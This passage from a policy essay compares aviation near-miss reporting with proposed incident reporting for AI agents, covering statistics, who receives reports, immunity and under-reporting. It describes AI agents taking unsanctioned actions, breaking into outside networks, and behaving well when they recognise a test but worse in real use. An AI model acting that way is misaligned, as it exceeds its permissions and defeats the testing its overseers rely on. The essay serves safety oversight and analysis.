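| Precursor | Runs needed in each period | At 10,000 runs a month | At 1 million runs a month |
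|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 runs | 36,000 | 3.6 months | About a day |
| Once in a million runs | 36 million | 300 years | 3 years |

A developer with heavy traffic can measure common precursors before it replaces the model, but not rare ones, which may be the ones that precede the worst accidents. Pooling data from several companies helps less than it does in aviation because the companies run different models. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, two models took unsanctioned actions at such different rates that an average would not accurately describe either model.

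Aircraft change as well, and the 737 MAX showed that a new version of an old type can have a new hazard. But an airline may fly the same type for twenty years, which gives it time to learn that type's weaknesses.

Supporters of incident reporting can answer that the hazard is often outside the model. An internet connection left open by mistake is dangerous whichever agent is running, and so is a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit such mistakes. That advice came from incidents with particular models, but it should remain useful after developers retire those models. A database organised around failed controls would therefore go out of date more slowly than one organised around models.

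Unlike airlines, developers can also rerun an old incident with a new model. The federal guidance asks them to preserve models and test environments for as long as an investigation needs them. If they kept a library of these, they could test each new model on every known failure before release. A failure would be a useful warning, though passing wouldn't show that the model was safe in new situations.

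### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Replaying old incidents works only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in them. In the other 20% it takes an unsanctioned action one time in 20. The test then shows:

0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 5% = 1%

If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its true rate in use is 5%. More testing doesn't correct the developer's estimate. After 10,000 runs, the developer would have a narrow 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2%, which excludes the 5% rate.

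A test can also make models look worse than they are. The newer models in Anthropic's simulations acted harmfully only after recognising the simulation, so they might be more careful with real systems. An analyst who doesn't know whether a test overstates or understates the risk can't correct for the error.

Aviation has a mild version of this problem, because a pilot is likely to fly more carefully with an examiner in the cockpit. Airlines deal with it by recording every ordinary flight. AI developers could give more weight to transcripts of real work. An agent might behave well because it expects someone to read the transcript, but this does no harm if the developer monitors all its work, since the agent then has no unmonitored work in which to behave differently. The problem remains for tests before release, when no record of real work exists, and for any action too dangerous for a developer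 to wait until it happens in real use.

### Who should receive the reports

The FAA's own reporting program failed in 1975 because people would not confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The American government risks repeating this mistake with AI. Its Super Intelligence Force is designing the process by which AI companies would report their mistakes. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said in October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". The task force also includes the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies over product safety.

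NIST would be a more natural recipient, because it writes standards and doesn't punish companies. But its AI centre has an annual budget of only $15 million, according to Delo, while the UK AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. NIST would need more staff to read thousands of detailed reports, and companies would need a legal promise that it wouldn't pass identifiable reports to enforcement agencies.

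SAFE puts the industry in charge and admits governments as "non-controlling observers". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported his own airspace violation to NASA, objects that the draft has no equivalent of NASA. He proposes that, by default, individual reports stay confidential and the lessons become public, with narrow exceptions reviewed by someone other than the affected company. ASRS works this way, and the same approach would let a small developer outside the alliance learn from its members' mistakes. He also wants international bodies to help decide what counts as an incident, because the definitions will be hard to change once companies have built their software around them.

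### Who could act on them

Developers can act on their own systems faster than any airline can, as OpenAI did once its staff understood the July break-in. AI therefore meets this condition well when the hazard is inside one company and its managers want to fix it.

It is much less clear who would act when developers don't want to. SAFE could recommend controls but not impose them. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September doesn't require them to notify regulators, Delo notes, and the Super Intelligence Force isn't a regulator itself. An analyst at SAFE who found that one member kept resuming tests too early would have no power to stop it, much as the controllers at Reagan National had no power to move the helicopter route.

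GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends requiring developers to produce plans for fixing failures and having someone check that they carry them out. CAST works without legal powers, but the FAA is a member, and the other members know it can write a rule if cooperation fails.

### The case for collecting near misses now

AI doesn't need to meet all six conditions before reports become useful. A single report of a fault can help every company that has the same fault, even if nobody can calculate how often it occurs.

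Suppose ten developers use the same misconfigured test network, and each has a 5% chance per month of an agent breaking into an outside organisation through it. If nobody shares a warning and nobody fixes the network, 4.6 of the ten can expect at least one break-in within a year:

10 × (1 − 0.95^12) = 4.6

If one of them reports a near miss at the start of the year and all ten close the gap within a month, the expected number is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The benefit depends on companies acting quickly and reading each other's warnings. It doesn't require knowing the 5% figure, a stable model or a common unit of exposure. Similarly, OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

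Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be SAFE's most valuable data. Break-ins become public because they have victims, but when an agent tests a barrier and fails to get through, no one outside the company has a reason to mention it. Supporters can add that waiting for a catastrophe would repeat the mistake officials made before the Grand Canyon collision.

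### Immunity for pilots and for companies

Critics object that a waiver designed for pilots would be too generous to large companies. A pilot gains nothing from an honest mistake and may die from it, whereas a company can gain months on its competitors by skipping a check. A promise of immunity might make skipping the check more attractive. A commenter on Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies such a deal after the summer's incidents. Broad immunity could also leave the victims of a break-in without compensation.

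But aviation's protections are narrower than this objection suggests. The waiver for pilots excludes deliberate violations, accidents and crimes, and it doesn't prevent lawsuits. The rules on flight recordings also protect companies, but the FAA can still act on other evidence of the same event.

An AI law could make the same distinction between the report and the event. Regulators and plaintiffs couldn't use the report, but they could still hold a company liable for what its agent did if they could prove it from logs or the victim's evidence. Hoefer points out that a frank report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff wants to know. Insiders could still learn from a protected report where the evidence is, so some companies will prefer not to write one. A duty to report serious events, with protection for companies that report early, would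 make it riskier to stay silent. GovAI recommends both compulsory reporting of near misses and a trial of safe harbours.

Individual employees are a closer match to pilots than their employers are. An engineer who accidentally connects a test to the internet might report it promptly if her employer couldn't fire her for it and an outside body kept her name secret. Governments could protect her without also protecting her employer.

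### Who decides what the public learns

A voluntary system leaves developers in control of the evidence. The same commenter made a good comparison with air traffic control, where controllers can see a dangerous encounter on radar whether or not a pilot reports it. AI has no equivalent way to detect incidents that developers don't report. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists. That is true, but if companies leave out their worst cases, a common record could mislead people more than having no record.

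Outsiders can partly fill the gap, and they can also help estimate how much is missing. Suppose developers report 40 break-ins in a year. Victims and independent researchers find 20 without using those reports, and five of the 20 are also on the developers' list. The developers have then reported a quarter of the cases that outsiders found. If that share holds for all break-ins, the true total is:

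40 ÷ (5 ÷ 20) = 160

The method assumes that the two groups find cases independently. But a noisy break-in is easier for both to notice, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate would still give the public a rough minimum that doesn't depend on trusting the developers.

To do this, outsiders need to know whose agent they are looking at, and Hugging Face at first did not know. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer, and rules on which data developers must preserve, which together would be the closest equivalent to aviation's radar.

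### Failures that come without warning

Near-miss data can't help prevent a failure without near misses beforehand, and the 737 MAX had almost none before its first crash. The AI equivalent might be a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave that no earlier model had. Reports about earlier models would then be reassuring only because those models never had that opportunity.

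A dangerous action can still occur after a very large number of runs without one. By the rule of three, a million runs without a particular dangerous action rule out only rates above three per million. If customers then start 100 million runs a month, that record is consistent with up to 300 such actions every month. The record also can't be used to estimate a risk that appears only once the agent has new tools.

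Supporters can reply that there were warnings about the MAX while Boeing was developing it. A data system for AI should therefore collect surprising test results and engineers' concerns before release, along with incidents from real use. That would catch some novel failures but miss those that a model shows only outside tests. To guard against those, a developer has to limit what an agent could do if it misbehaved, and shouldn't relax the limits just because nobody has reported a problem.
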